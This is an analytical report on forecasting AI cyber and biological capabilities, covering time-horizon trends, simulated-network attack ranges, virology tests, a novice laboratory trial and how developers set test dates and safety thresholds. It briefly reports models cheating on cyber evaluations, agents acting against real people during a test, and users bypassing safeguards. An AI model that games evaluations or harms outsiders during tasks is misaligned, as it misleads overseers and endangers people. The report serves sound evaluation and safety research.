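In its later study of token budgets, AISI estimated that frontier models had an 80% horizon of roughly 2 hours with the same limit of 2.5 million tokens. That is three times the 40 minutes expected at the faster rate. It is about seven months ahead of the faster rate and 17 months ahead of the slower one. To grow from 16 minutes to 2 hours by April, the horizon would have had to double about every nine weeks.

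These figures start from one model, whereas AISI's trend is a line fitted to several. If the starting model is above or below the line, the extrapolation will be too high or too low by the same factor. Here it is probably too low, because AISI fits the line only to the most capable models and, in its comparison of open and closed models, describes Sonnet 4.5 as below the cyber frontier. If the line stood at 32 minutes in September, the faster rate would give 80 minutes in April, and a 2-hour horizon would be less than three months ahead of the trend.

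### Why the size of the miss is unclear

Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks on every attempt, even with the token limit. GPT-5.5 always completed five of them, and it always completed the sixth when AISI removed the limit. The longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours, so these results put almost no upper bound on either model's time horizon.

For example, suppose that success falls with task length along the logistic curve used for time horizons, with b = 1, and that all six tasks take 10 hours. A model with a 90% chance of completing each task then has an 80% horizon of about 22 hours, and one with a 99% chance has an 80% horizon of nearly 250 hours. If each model attempts each task once, the weaker one completes all six 53% of the time and the stronger one 94% of the time. Six successes therefore can't distinguish them, although their horizons differ by about 16 months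 of progress at the February rate.

The reported horizon of 2 hours is hard to reconcile with the perfect scores. On the same curve, a model with an 80% horizon of 2 hours would complete a 10-hour task only 44% of the time, and would have less than a 1% chance of completing six such tasks in a row. AISI gave the figure for the frontier as a whole, so it may describe the fitted trend more than Mythos Preview. Failures on shorter tasks can also lower an estimate. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that an earlier version of the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level tasks, even with up to 50 million tokens. Some tasks that are quick for an expert are evidently still hard for a model. The 2-hour figure is best read as a cautious estimate.

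The token limit also lowers the result, as AISI intended. Without it, success rates in May were too high for AISI to calculate a horizon. The later study's estimate with 50 million tokens was 14 hours, longer than any task in the May version of the suite, so it depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve.

Cheating could bias the results in the other direction. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If a model recovers the hidden string through an unintended shortcut and nobody notices, it gets credit for a skill it may not have.

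### Attacks on simulated networks

AISI's cyber ranges provide a check that doesn't rely on fitting a curve to how long tasks take humans. The Last Ones is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 computers on four subnetworks. The attacker starts with access to the network, and AISI estimates a human expert would need 20 hours to take it over. Cooling Tower is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on both ranges. Performance rose in proportion to the logarithm of the compute used during the attack, with no sign of a plateau.

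In its April test, AISI gave each run up to 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. The average number of steps had therefore given more warning of this result than the number of complete attacks.

AISI later received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 for the earlier checkpoint. This is weak evidence of improvement on its own, because two equally able models would show an increase at least this large about one time in five. But the newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier one had never completed it, because it got stuck in the parts of the range made up of ordinary office computers.

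Both networks are easier targets than a well-run company's network because they have no security staff to respond to an intrusion and the models are not penalized for triggering alerts. The results therefore show what the models can do against small, weakly defended networks once someone has gained access.

### Epoch AI's cyber index

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) compared the models with a different trend, a straight line fitted to frontier scores since early 2025 on an index combining about fifteen cyber benchmarks. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the line, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Neither interval includes zero, so both models probably beat the trend, but the size of Mythos Preview's lead is uncertain.

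The 7-month lead on Epoch's index matches the lead calculated from AISI's horizons at the faster rate. This match is only limited confirmation, because Epoch's index includes AISI's capture-the-flag tasks and ranges. Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from those ranges and three other tests: ExploitBench, ExploitGym and Anthropic's SCONE-Bench, a set of 405 previously exploited smart contracts (programs that hold cryptocurrency).

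Epoch also had to make several judgements to combine the benchmarks. Some results count a single attempt, while others count a task as solved if any of 8, 12 or 16 attempts succeeds. On ExploitGym, Epoch treated 65% as the highest achievable score, because the benchmark's developers estimated that only 60% to 70% of its vulnerabilities could be exploited in the required way. Any maximum of 50% or more led to similar results.

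The choice of checkpoint explains much of the public disagreement about Mythos Preview. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that Anthropic had expected rivals to need 6 to 18 months to match the model. Within weeks, GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 runs, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview, and did better on some capture-the-flag tasks. But those comparisons used an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI found that the version Anthropic gave to its partners in April was much stronger, and that several of the benchmarks were too close to saturation to show the difference. By Epoch's index, GPT-5.5 was still about four months of progress behind. Anthropic's forecast looks badly wrong against the early checkpoint. Against the April version, it may have somewhat underestimated or overestimated Anthropic's lead, because a four-month gap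 in April doesn't establish when OpenAI caught up.

### Lyptus Research and Peters

Independent studies can show whether AISI's earlier trend was specific to its own tasks. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, used 291 tasks and the help of ten security professionals. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, it estimated a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. With 2 million tokens, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had 50% horizons of a little over 3 hours.

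These horizons agree fairly well with AISI's, although the two organisations used different success rates. If METR's ratio between 50% and 80% horizons, which is between 4 and 6, also holds for cyber tasks, a 50% horizon of 3.2 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of 32 to 48 minutes. Extrapolating Sonnet 4.5's 16-minute horizon to February 2026 at AISI's faster rate gives 30 minutes.

The Lyptus study did not include Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5, so it can't confirm the April jump. But progress may already have been speeding up. 4o4-ai's *Import AI 452* notes that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex were above both of Lyptus's trend lines.

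When Lyptus raised the token budget from 2 million to 10 million, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon grew from 3.1 hours to 10.5. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, the same gain would take ten months. Changing the token budget can therefore change a result by more than Mythos Preview's lead over Epoch's trend.

*AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) reported a six-minute horizon that doubled about every five months. Extending that trend to February 2026 gives about 18 minutes, a tenth of what Lyptus measured. Most of this gap probably comes from measurement. Peters relied on single attempts and mostly AI-assisted time estimates, and all his longer tasks came from capture-the-flag competitions. He based many of his estimates on competition times from Cybench, which are hard to compare with ordinary working times, and he agreed with a commenter that this could help explain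 why his horizons were so much shorter than METR's. His growth rate was close to Lyptus's even though his horizons were far too short. A constant error in human times does not change a trend's slope, but it would badly mislead anyone using that trend to predict when models can do an eight-hour task.

### Writing exploits and finding flaws

An intruder has to find a weakness in software and then write an exploit, which is code or input that uses the weakness to do something forbidden. Anthropic said that Mythos Preview was a leap forward in both, but the evidence is much stronger for writing exploits.

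ExploitBench gives a model descriptions of 41 real vulnerabilities in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. The model earns credit for each of 16 increasingly powerful capabilities, up to running code of its choice. ExploitGym has 898 vulnerabilities in V8, the Linux kernel and other programs, and a model earns credit only for running code of its choice. Because the model receives a description of each flaw, both benchmarks test its ability to exploit flaws much more than its ability to find them. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview did much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits, and Anthropic found the same in its own tests on real software.

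The best models had saturated every public vulnerability-finding benchmark that Epoch AI knew of, so the main evidence is the number of vulnerabilities that companies disclosed. Among 21 large organisations, disclosures of high-severity and critical vulnerabilities were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. In June they reached about 1,500, more than 3.5 times the monthly record from before Mythos Preview (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

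But spending rose at the same time. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave companies access to the model so they could secure their software, offered up to $100 million in usage credits. An older model might have found many of the same flaws if companies had spent as much on it. Several models also contributed. CyberScoop's *Researchers say AI just broke every benchmark for autonomous cyber capability* reports that the security company Palo Alto Networks scanned more than 130 products and published advisories for 26 CVEs (entries in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities), covering 75 issues. It usually publishes fewer than five CVEs a month. The company had tested Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.7 and a cyber version of GPT-5.5.

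The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one new low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more than the earlier tools. Curl is only one project, and among the most heavily audited anywhere, so there may have been little left to find. Epoch concluded that earlier models were already very good at discovery, and that Mythos Preview's advantage lies more in raising fewer false alarms and judging which flaws are serious. Its skill at writing exploits helps here, since a working exploit proves that a flaw is real.

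A fair comparison would give old and new models the same code and the same budget, then count the confirmed flaws each finds. Until someone runs that comparison, forecasters should treat exploitation and discovery as separate trends. The April results support revising the exploitation forecast with some confidence, but not the discovery forecast.

### Results since June 2026

In May AISI couldn't tell whether the two models were an isolated jump or part of a faster trend. Later results could help answer this, but the record has a gap because AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after AI agents with internet access took action against real people and organisations during a test. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most evaluations could resume.

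The longest comparable series comes from CyScenarioBench, a test of complete, multi-stage attacks by the security company Irregular. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex completed none of the scenarios. Mythos Preview succeeded in 29.2% of runs, and Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, succeeded in 36.7%. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 27% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 59% for GPT-6 Astra, which succeeded at least once on 9 of the 10 scenarios. Epoch confirmed with Irregular that results from different developers are comparable. Progress clearly continued after April, but this series can't be used to compare the rates before and after Mythos Preview, because the earlier scores of zero give little indication of how fast ability was rising then.

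Irregular also runs FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges on real software and hardware with no planted weaknesses. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. GPT-6 Astra found and exploited several previously unknown flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol missed, and its successful runs cost less at the same price per token. This comparison is closer to the fair one that was missing for Mythos Preview, although many of the challenges combine discovery with exploitation.

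The gains were uneven. Neither model solved any of the hardest FrontierCyber challenges, and their scores on evasion tasks were almost identical (52% and 51%). GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on challenges that Irregular had labelled easy, medium and hard (14%, 15% and 17%), so predicted difficulty was a poor guide to its performance.

AISI's most striking later result came from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger defences and no deliberately planted route in, which AISI spent five months building with the security firm SpecterOps. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both models took over the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, quotes AISI's chief executive as writing that "we expected this range to hold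 for a lot longer". AISI's informal forecast had therefore underestimated progress again, seven months after the April models exceeded its trend.

The test had important limits. AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

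GPT-5.6 Sol could not complete the Zero Energy range and GPT-6 Astra saturated it, so success rates on it can't provide a doubling time. The models that succeed still differ in time and cost. Constantin gives medians of 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, and 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Recording these figures would let evaluators track progress on a range after every model can complete it.

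Software results provide an indirect check on the cyber doubling time. AISI calculated that METR's results implied a doubling time of 4.2 months for 80% software horizons since late 2024, close to its own cyber estimate. By November 2026 the doubling time in METR's trend was about 110 days, or 3.6 months. If cyber ability kept pace with software ability, its growth has sped up since February but is still much slower than the nine-week doubling implied by the simple extrapolation from Sonnet 4.5.

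An isolated jump in April followed by a long pause no longer fits the evidence. A lasting doubling time well below 4.7 months is plausible, but it is unproven because the old tests became too easy and the new ones have almost no results from older models. Evaluators could fill part of this gap by running older models such as Opus 4.6 on the newer ranges and counting the steps they complete, if developers keep those models available.

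## Biological risk: proxy tests, expert forecasts and laboratory trials

Evaluators can test each new model's cyber ability by repeating a realistic attack on a simulated network. The closest safe equivalent in biology is a trial in which people do weeks of laboratory work with or without AI models. As of early December 2026, only one research group appears to have published a large trial of this kind, so forecasters rely mostly on cheaper tests that involve no laboratory work.

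### Four kinds of evidence

Knowledge questions test recall of facts about biology. Troubleshooting tests measure the ability to identify what went wrong in a described experiment or how to fix it. In studies of written plans and other computer work, people work with or without a model, and their results are graded by experts or against an answer key. Laboratory trials measure what people achieve with real cells and equipment.

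| Evidence | Models measured | Can a forecaster fit a trend? |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | Almost every frontier model | Yes, until scores saturate |
| Troubleshooting tests | Five in one public series from 2024–25, and others since | Roughly, if the questions stay the same |
| Written plans and computer work | One or a few per study | No, because each study sets its own tasks |
| Laboratory trials | One generation, from mid-2025, apart from small pilots | No |

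There is less evidence from tests that come closer to measuring real danger. Frontier models outscored experts on knowledge questions long ago, so a few more points there hardly change anyone's view of the risk. Developers are still adding tests that fall between knowledge questions and laboratory trials. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks that require models to interpret raw data from routine experiments, including the ambiguous results that exam-style questions tend to leave out.

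### The Virology Capabilities Test

The best-known troubleshooting test is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). Virologists wrote and reviewed its questions, which concern practical laboratory problems and often include images. Each question comes with a list of statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects all the true statements and no false ones. With four statements, a random guess has a 1 in 16 chance of being correct, and longer lists lower that chance.

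*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that virologists correctly answered 22.1% of test questions in their own fields, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* reports that successive models outperformed a growing share of experts: 53% for GPT-4o, 67% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 75% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 89% for o1 and 95% for o3. These models came out within about a year of each other.

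The direction is clear, but percentiles are a poor basis for a long extrapolation because they depend on which experts took the test and can't rise once a model beats all of them. Raw scores are a better basis only if evaluators keep the questions the same. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) leaves out the 172 of 279 questions that require images, so its result can't extend the earlier series. A score near 44% also has a standard error of almost 5 points on the remaining 107 text questions, compared with 3 points on all 279.

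### What experts expected in 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts in biosecurity or laboratory biology and 22 superforecasters. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 27 had expertise in both fields. One question was when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the VCT.

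Most respondents thought this would happen after 2030, but o3 had matched the top team by April 2025, only months after the survey, according to a comparison the institute ran with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. The typical forecast was more than five years too late. The respondents probably had no series of scores to extrapolate, because the developers published the test only at the end of that April. Few forecasters who had seen the percentiles above would have put the next step in the 2030s.

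The survey also asked experts for the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% on the assumption that AI had matched the top virology team. Although o3 had already met this condition, the experts' current estimate of the risk is not necessarily 1.5%.

That conclusion is premature because most respondents were imagining a success years earlier than they expected. Their higher figure may therefore reflect surprise at the general pace of AI, as well as the importance of this one ability. In the second half of 2025, after o3's result was known, the institute surveyed a different panel, which again gave a median of 0.3% for a very similar outcome. The comparison is rough because the panels had different members, but it suggests that experts didn't simply raise their estimates fivefold when a model passed the test.

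Later events cannot settle which figure was right either, because a year without an epidemic is almost equally likely at an annual risk of 0.3% or 1.5%. It would take about 250 such years in a row to favour the lower figure by 20 to 1. Researchers can check forecasts of biological catastrophe only through intermediate results, such as test scores and trials.

### Written plans and computer work

The first controlled studies asked people to plan a biological attack on paper. Chan and colleagues summarise two of them. OpenAI tested 100 people and found at most a mild, non-significant benefit from GPT-4 over the internet alone. The research organisation RAND found no significant difference between plans that teams made with and without a model. Both studies used models that are now several generations old.

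Later studies, including the one in which a frontier model multiplied non-experts' odds of writing a feasible protocol by 4.7, found larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices up to 13 hours for some tasks and let them use several 2025 models together. The models multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%. On the VCT, novices with models scored 27.7%, novices without them scored 5.1%, and experts scored 22.2%.

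Only ten people answered the question sets, switching between the two conditions from task to task, so the results depend heavily on how those ten used the models. The participants usually did worse than the best model did alone. The models gave no advantage on one long virology task. Zhang and colleagues had given every participant the key scientific paper for that task, and they suspect this removed the need for a literature search, which the models would have helped with.

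Studies like these are hard to compare because they use different participants, tasks and standards of success. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) proposes that evaluators fix all three in advance. The framework, from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, defines a non-expert as someone with a little relevant education, restricts scenarios to attacks that could cause at least 100 casualties, and counts uplift as material only if it is both statistically significant and large enough to matter.

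Researchers tried this study design on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios with three groups. The first group planned without a model on the first day and revised its plans with one on the second. The second group never used a model, and the third used one from the start. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used a model. Comparing people who started with a model to those who started without one shows how much it helps people make a plan from scratch. Comparing the first group's original and revised plans shows how much a model helps people improve an existing plan.

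In the second comparison, nobody revised a plan without a model, so some of any improvement could come from the extra day. The study confirmed material uplift only for radiological scenarios, although some model-assisted plans in other domains earned expert-level ratings for the quality of their instructions. An evaluator who chose the measure after seeing the results could have reported danger in every domain or in just one.

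### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory trial of whether LLMs help novices perform biology tasks. The non-profit Active Site ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The trial's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, which advised on the design but had no authority over it.

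The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. The 76 people in one group could use the internet but no AI models. The 77 in the other could also use frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4 and o3, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI models. The participants then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, in which they worked alone and could attempt each task as often as they liked.

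The five tasks represented stages in building a virus from its genetic sequence, but used unconnected, harmless materials. Participants had to handle small volumes of liquid, grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a harmless virus and measure RNA. The main outcome was success in all three core tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus). Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had produced them.

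| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio of success rates (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (P = 0.059) |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 (P = 0.025) |
| All three core tasks, statistical model | – | – | 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35) |
| A typical task, statistical model | – | – | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

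P is the probability of a difference at least this large in the models' favour if the models had no effect. The researchers had set 0.05 as the threshold for significance, and neither the main result nor any result for an individual task in the full groups met it. The last two rows come from an analysis that Hong and colleagues designed after seeing how few people had finished. It pools all five tasks and gives an 86% probability that models help with a typical task.

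Partial progress favoured the models more consistently. The group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, and it grew cells successfully about six days earlier on average. For each of the four tasks after liquid handling, the probability that models helped people get further was between 81% and 96%. Yet both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and people who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

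### What the trial could and couldn't detect

Only nine people completed all three core tasks. If three more in the group with models had done so, that group would have had a small advantage. The interval for the main result includes both a fourfold reduction in success and a 2.6-fold increase, so models could have hindered people, made no difference or helped quite a lot.

The researchers chose the number of participants based on expected success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. The internet group's actual success rate was 6.6%, which left the trial with only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, equivalent to a success rate of about 12%. An 80% chance would have required roughly 310 people in each group, four times as many as took part.

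The trial did provide strong evidence against a large effect. Of the 77 people in the group with models, 4 succeeded, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of about 2% to 13%. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the result. The median forecast for the internet group was 12%, not far above the actual 6.6%, but the median forecast for the group with models was 27%, well above the interval.

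Superforecasters came closest to the observed success rates, with median forecasts of 8% and 16%, while virologists expected 30% and 40%. The virologists overestimated novices in general, but the ratio of their two forecasts, which measures the expected effect of AI, was 1.3, close to the 1.4 that the pooled analysis later estimated. The superforecasters' ratio was 2. The ranking therefore depends on whether forecasts are scored on success rates or on the effect of AI, and it is uncertain in either case because the groups were small.

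Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the result, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, which is a sensible size of revision for one imprecise trial.

### Why the result dates quickly

One of the trial's senior researchers recalls in a post for METR (2026) that four new frontier models came out while it was running. By the time the results appeared in February 2026, the models tested were at least six months old. Users and tools also change. In the trial, 40% of the group with models never uploaded an image, though photographs can help diagnose a failed experiment.

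Some of the models' failures were mistakes that better models could avoid. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a study for SecureBio and RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations. They focused on the DNA assembly task, which began with choosing materials and a method, a step people could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the group with models as choosing the right materials. But many of them had also ordered wrong ones, and only 29 used a combination and method that could work, of whom 12 succeeded.

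That puts success at the hands-on stage as high as 41%, rather than the 21% the original count implied. So lack of manual skill was a smaller obstacle than it had seemed, and bad advice was a larger one. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, and they expect future trials to find more uplift.

By a rough calculation, if better advice had led 90% of the 77 people to a workable choice, and 41% of those had then succeeded, overall success on this task would have been 37% instead of 16%. The people who did choose correctly were probably more able than the rest, so 37% is too optimistic. If only 20% of the additional people making a workable choice had succeeded, the overall rate would still have been 26%. This calculation covers only one of the three core tasks, and it can't replace another trial.

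No large laboratory trial with 2026 models seems to be public yet. The first trial's senior researcher proposes running one every six months and argues that money isn't the main obstacle. The first trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for developing the VCT and $2.9 million for another biology benchmark. Experienced staff are scarcer than money, and the first trial took four people more than a year.

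Even regular trials would reveal only large changes. After seeing the 2025 result, the forecasters expected a group with models to succeed 7% of the time in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. If the success rate rose from 5.2% to 11%, the difference between two trials of the original size would be about 6 points, with a standard error of 4.4, so it could easily be due to chance. A rise to 25% would be easy to detect. Evaluators could track gradual progress better by counting the steps people complete, as they do for attacks on simulated networks.

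### Right about the test, wrong about the danger

Models matched virologists on a written test years earlier than forecasters expected. Forecasters then overestimated how much models would help novices in a laboratory. Even an exactly correct forecast of a test score can lead people to overestimate or underestimate the danger.

A high score can overstate the danger because a test supplies much of what a real project lacks. Virologists write the questions in precise technical language, whereas a novice may not know which facts to report and may not recognise a wrong answer. The trial was also easier than a real project in some ways, since participants were given a working laboratory and all the materials and did not have to join the stages together.

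A test or trial can also understate the danger. Someone determined to succeed could work for longer than eight weeks, and some real users might have more training. Chan and colleagues suggest that users with some university biology may benefit more than complete novices, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. Software that connects models to other tools raises ability further, and laboratory robots have already carried out some experiments from model-written instructions. A forecast based on unaided novices could therefore miss the users who pose the greatest risk, even if it is accurate for novices.

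For the same reason, the fourfold effect in Zhang and colleagues' study and the 1.4-fold estimate from the laboratory can't be treated as two points on a trend line. They come from different tasks, and one is an odds ratio while the other is a ratio of success rates. Chan and colleagues warn against comparing such estimates directly and recommend measuring planning, troubleshooting and physical work separately for each type of user.

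### Precaution and its critics

As long as models scored worse than experts, developers could use quick tests to argue that the risk was low. High scores on the same tests don't prove that the risk is high, so they leave developers uncertain whether a model has crossed a threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need them, though it hadn't established that it was. Anthropic's own trials, in which novices planned how to acquire biological weapons, contributed to the decision.

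The argument for acting early is that safeguards take months to build, whereas a trial may reveal a problem only after release. A developer can also loosen the safeguards on a model it hosts, but can't recall one that people have downloaded. Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute survey thought safeguards could reduce the risk. Their median estimate was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but 0.4% if developers also prevented users from bypassing safeguards and suppliers had to screen orders for synthetic DNA. These are opinions about a hypothetical situation, and existing protections may be weaker. In Zhang and colleagues' study, nearly 90% of the participants with access to models reported no difficulty getting past safeguards.

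Critics doubt that the tests justify so much concern. In December 2024, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* reviewed the literature to ask whether the evidence supported the attention and resources that governments were devoting to the subject. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, which uses the VCT, describes it as a measure of relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out an attack from beginning to end. Safeguards also sometimes block legitimate scientific questions.

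Much of the disagreement concerns tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that critics treat very different skills as one barrier. It claims that novices can learn basic techniques within weeks, whereas the judgement to solve a new problem takes years to develop and may not be necessary for the simplest kinds of misuse.

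The trial supports part of each position. More than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells within eight weeks, more than the researchers had expected. But over 90% of both groups failed to complete the core tasks, even with the materials provided. This result is reassuring about what complete novices could do with mid-2025 models. It is much weaker evidence about trained people or newer models, and a developer deciding on safeguards today has to consider both.

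## Setting test dates and safety margins

If a developer waits for proof that a model has crossed a capability threshold, it has no time left to prepare. Forecasts help it decide when to test next and how far below the threshold to start building safeguards. Developers and evaluators sometimes also rely on a trend instead of running a test.

### Working back from a threshold

If h is the measured time horizon, H is the horizon at the threshold and d is the doubling time in months, the time left on the trend is:

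T = d × log₂(H/h)

Suppose the threshold is a horizon of 8 hours and evaluators have just measured 2 hours, so two doublings remain. They would take 16 months at AISI's first estimate of the cyber doubling time (8 months) and 9.4 months at its second (4.7 months). At the recent doubling time of 3.6 months in the software trend that Kinniment and colleagues updated in November 2026, they would take 7.2 months.

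The next model may also be ahead of the trend, as Claude Mythos Preview was by about 7 months on Epoch AI's cyber index. The table shows the months left if the next model follows the trend and, in brackets, if it is 7 months ahead.

| Measured horizon | Doubling time 8 months | Doubling time 4.7 months | Doubling time 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 16 (9) | 9.4 (2.4) | 7.2 (0.2) |
| 3 hours | 11.3 (4.3) | 6.7 (none) | 5.1 (none) |
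| 4 hours | 8 (1) | 4.7 (none) | 3.6 (none) |

The lower rows show what happens if better elicitation reveals a longer horizon in the same model. Each doubling of the measured horizon shortens the time left by one doubling time. The real effect can be larger. A sevenfold gain, which AISI got from a bigger token budget, would take this model past the threshold. A cautious developer might use the 4-hour row even without better elicitation, because the true horizon could easily be twice the measured one.

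Subtracting 7 months from every figure assumes that the early model is a bigger jump when progress is fast, because 7 months is 0.9 doublings at the slowest rate and 1.9 at the fastest. If the jump is instead always 1.5 doublings, which is 7 months at the middle rate, the time left from 2 hours is 4.1 months at the slowest rate, 2.4 at the middle rate and 1.8 at the fastest. A margin therefore needs a stated unit, either months or doublings.

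Testing a model and building safeguards also take time. Suppose a test takes half a month, safeguards take three months, and the developer allows 7 months for an unusually strong model. The developer then needs 10.5 months in total, so it should start work when the measured horizon reaches H × 2^(−10.5/d). This starting point is 3.2 hours at a doubling time of 8 months, 1.7 hours at 4.7 months and 1.1 hours at 3.6 months. If the measured horizon is 2 hours, a developer that assumes the slowest rate can wait about five months, but at either of the faster rates it should have started already.

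### What the policies require

This calculation needs a numerical threshold, but most published thresholds are not numerical. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares developers' cyber thresholds. OpenAI's "High" level covers a model that automates whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets". Google DeepMind's threshold refers to "sufficient uplift" with high-impact attacks, and version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy refers to the ability to "significantly enhance or automate" sophisticated destructive attacks.

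Jackson and colleagues criticise vague qualifiers and yes-or-no cut-offs without probabilities. Meta's threshold comes closest to a time horizon because it concerns software flaws that expert teams would need at least a month to find, but it doesn't give the size of the team. OpenAI's earlier draft framework suggested treating a model as high-risk if it more than doubled the productivity of people carrying out cyber operations. OpenAI later removed this figure, and Jackson and colleagues could not establish why.

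One proposal is to replace capability cut-offs with Bayesian networks, which link the probabilities of many factors, such as a model's skill and the attacker's expertise. A new test result would change the estimated risk without anyone having to declare that a model had passed a cut-off. However, many of the probabilities would have to come from expert judgement because data on AI-enabled attacks are sparse.

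Developers have been more specific about when to test. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, required a full assessment when a model's results had improved as much as would be expected from a fourfold increase in effective compute (compute adjusted for better training methods), or when six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. It also called for informal forecasts of how much test results would improve before the next round. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, aimed for tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The alert levels on its early-warning tests are below the real threshold, so a model should trigger an alert before it can cross the threshold between rounds.

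Testing at fixed calendar intervals becomes less cautious as progress speeds up. In six months, the horizon grows 1.7-fold if it doubles every 8 months and 3.2-fold if it doubles every 3.6 months. Tests triggered by compute growth happen sooner when scaling speeds up, but gains from better tools or elicitation can go untested unless developers count them toward the trigger too.

In Anthropic's July 2026 policy, the threshold for AI research depends partly on the rate of progress, and it applies if the company observes or expects a doubling of that rate. Anthropic tracks the rate in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, using the slope of a capability index. In October, METR considered a range of rates plausible, which Mowshowitz summarises as 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. That range extends well below and well above a doubling.

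A change in slope also takes time to detect. If an index that normally rises by 14 points a year starts rising by 28, the extra gain after three months is only 3.5 points, about the size of the uncertainty in a single model's score. A developer that waited for a clear change in slope would learn of the acceleration several months after it began. The words "or expects" allow Anthropic to act on a forecast before the change is clear.

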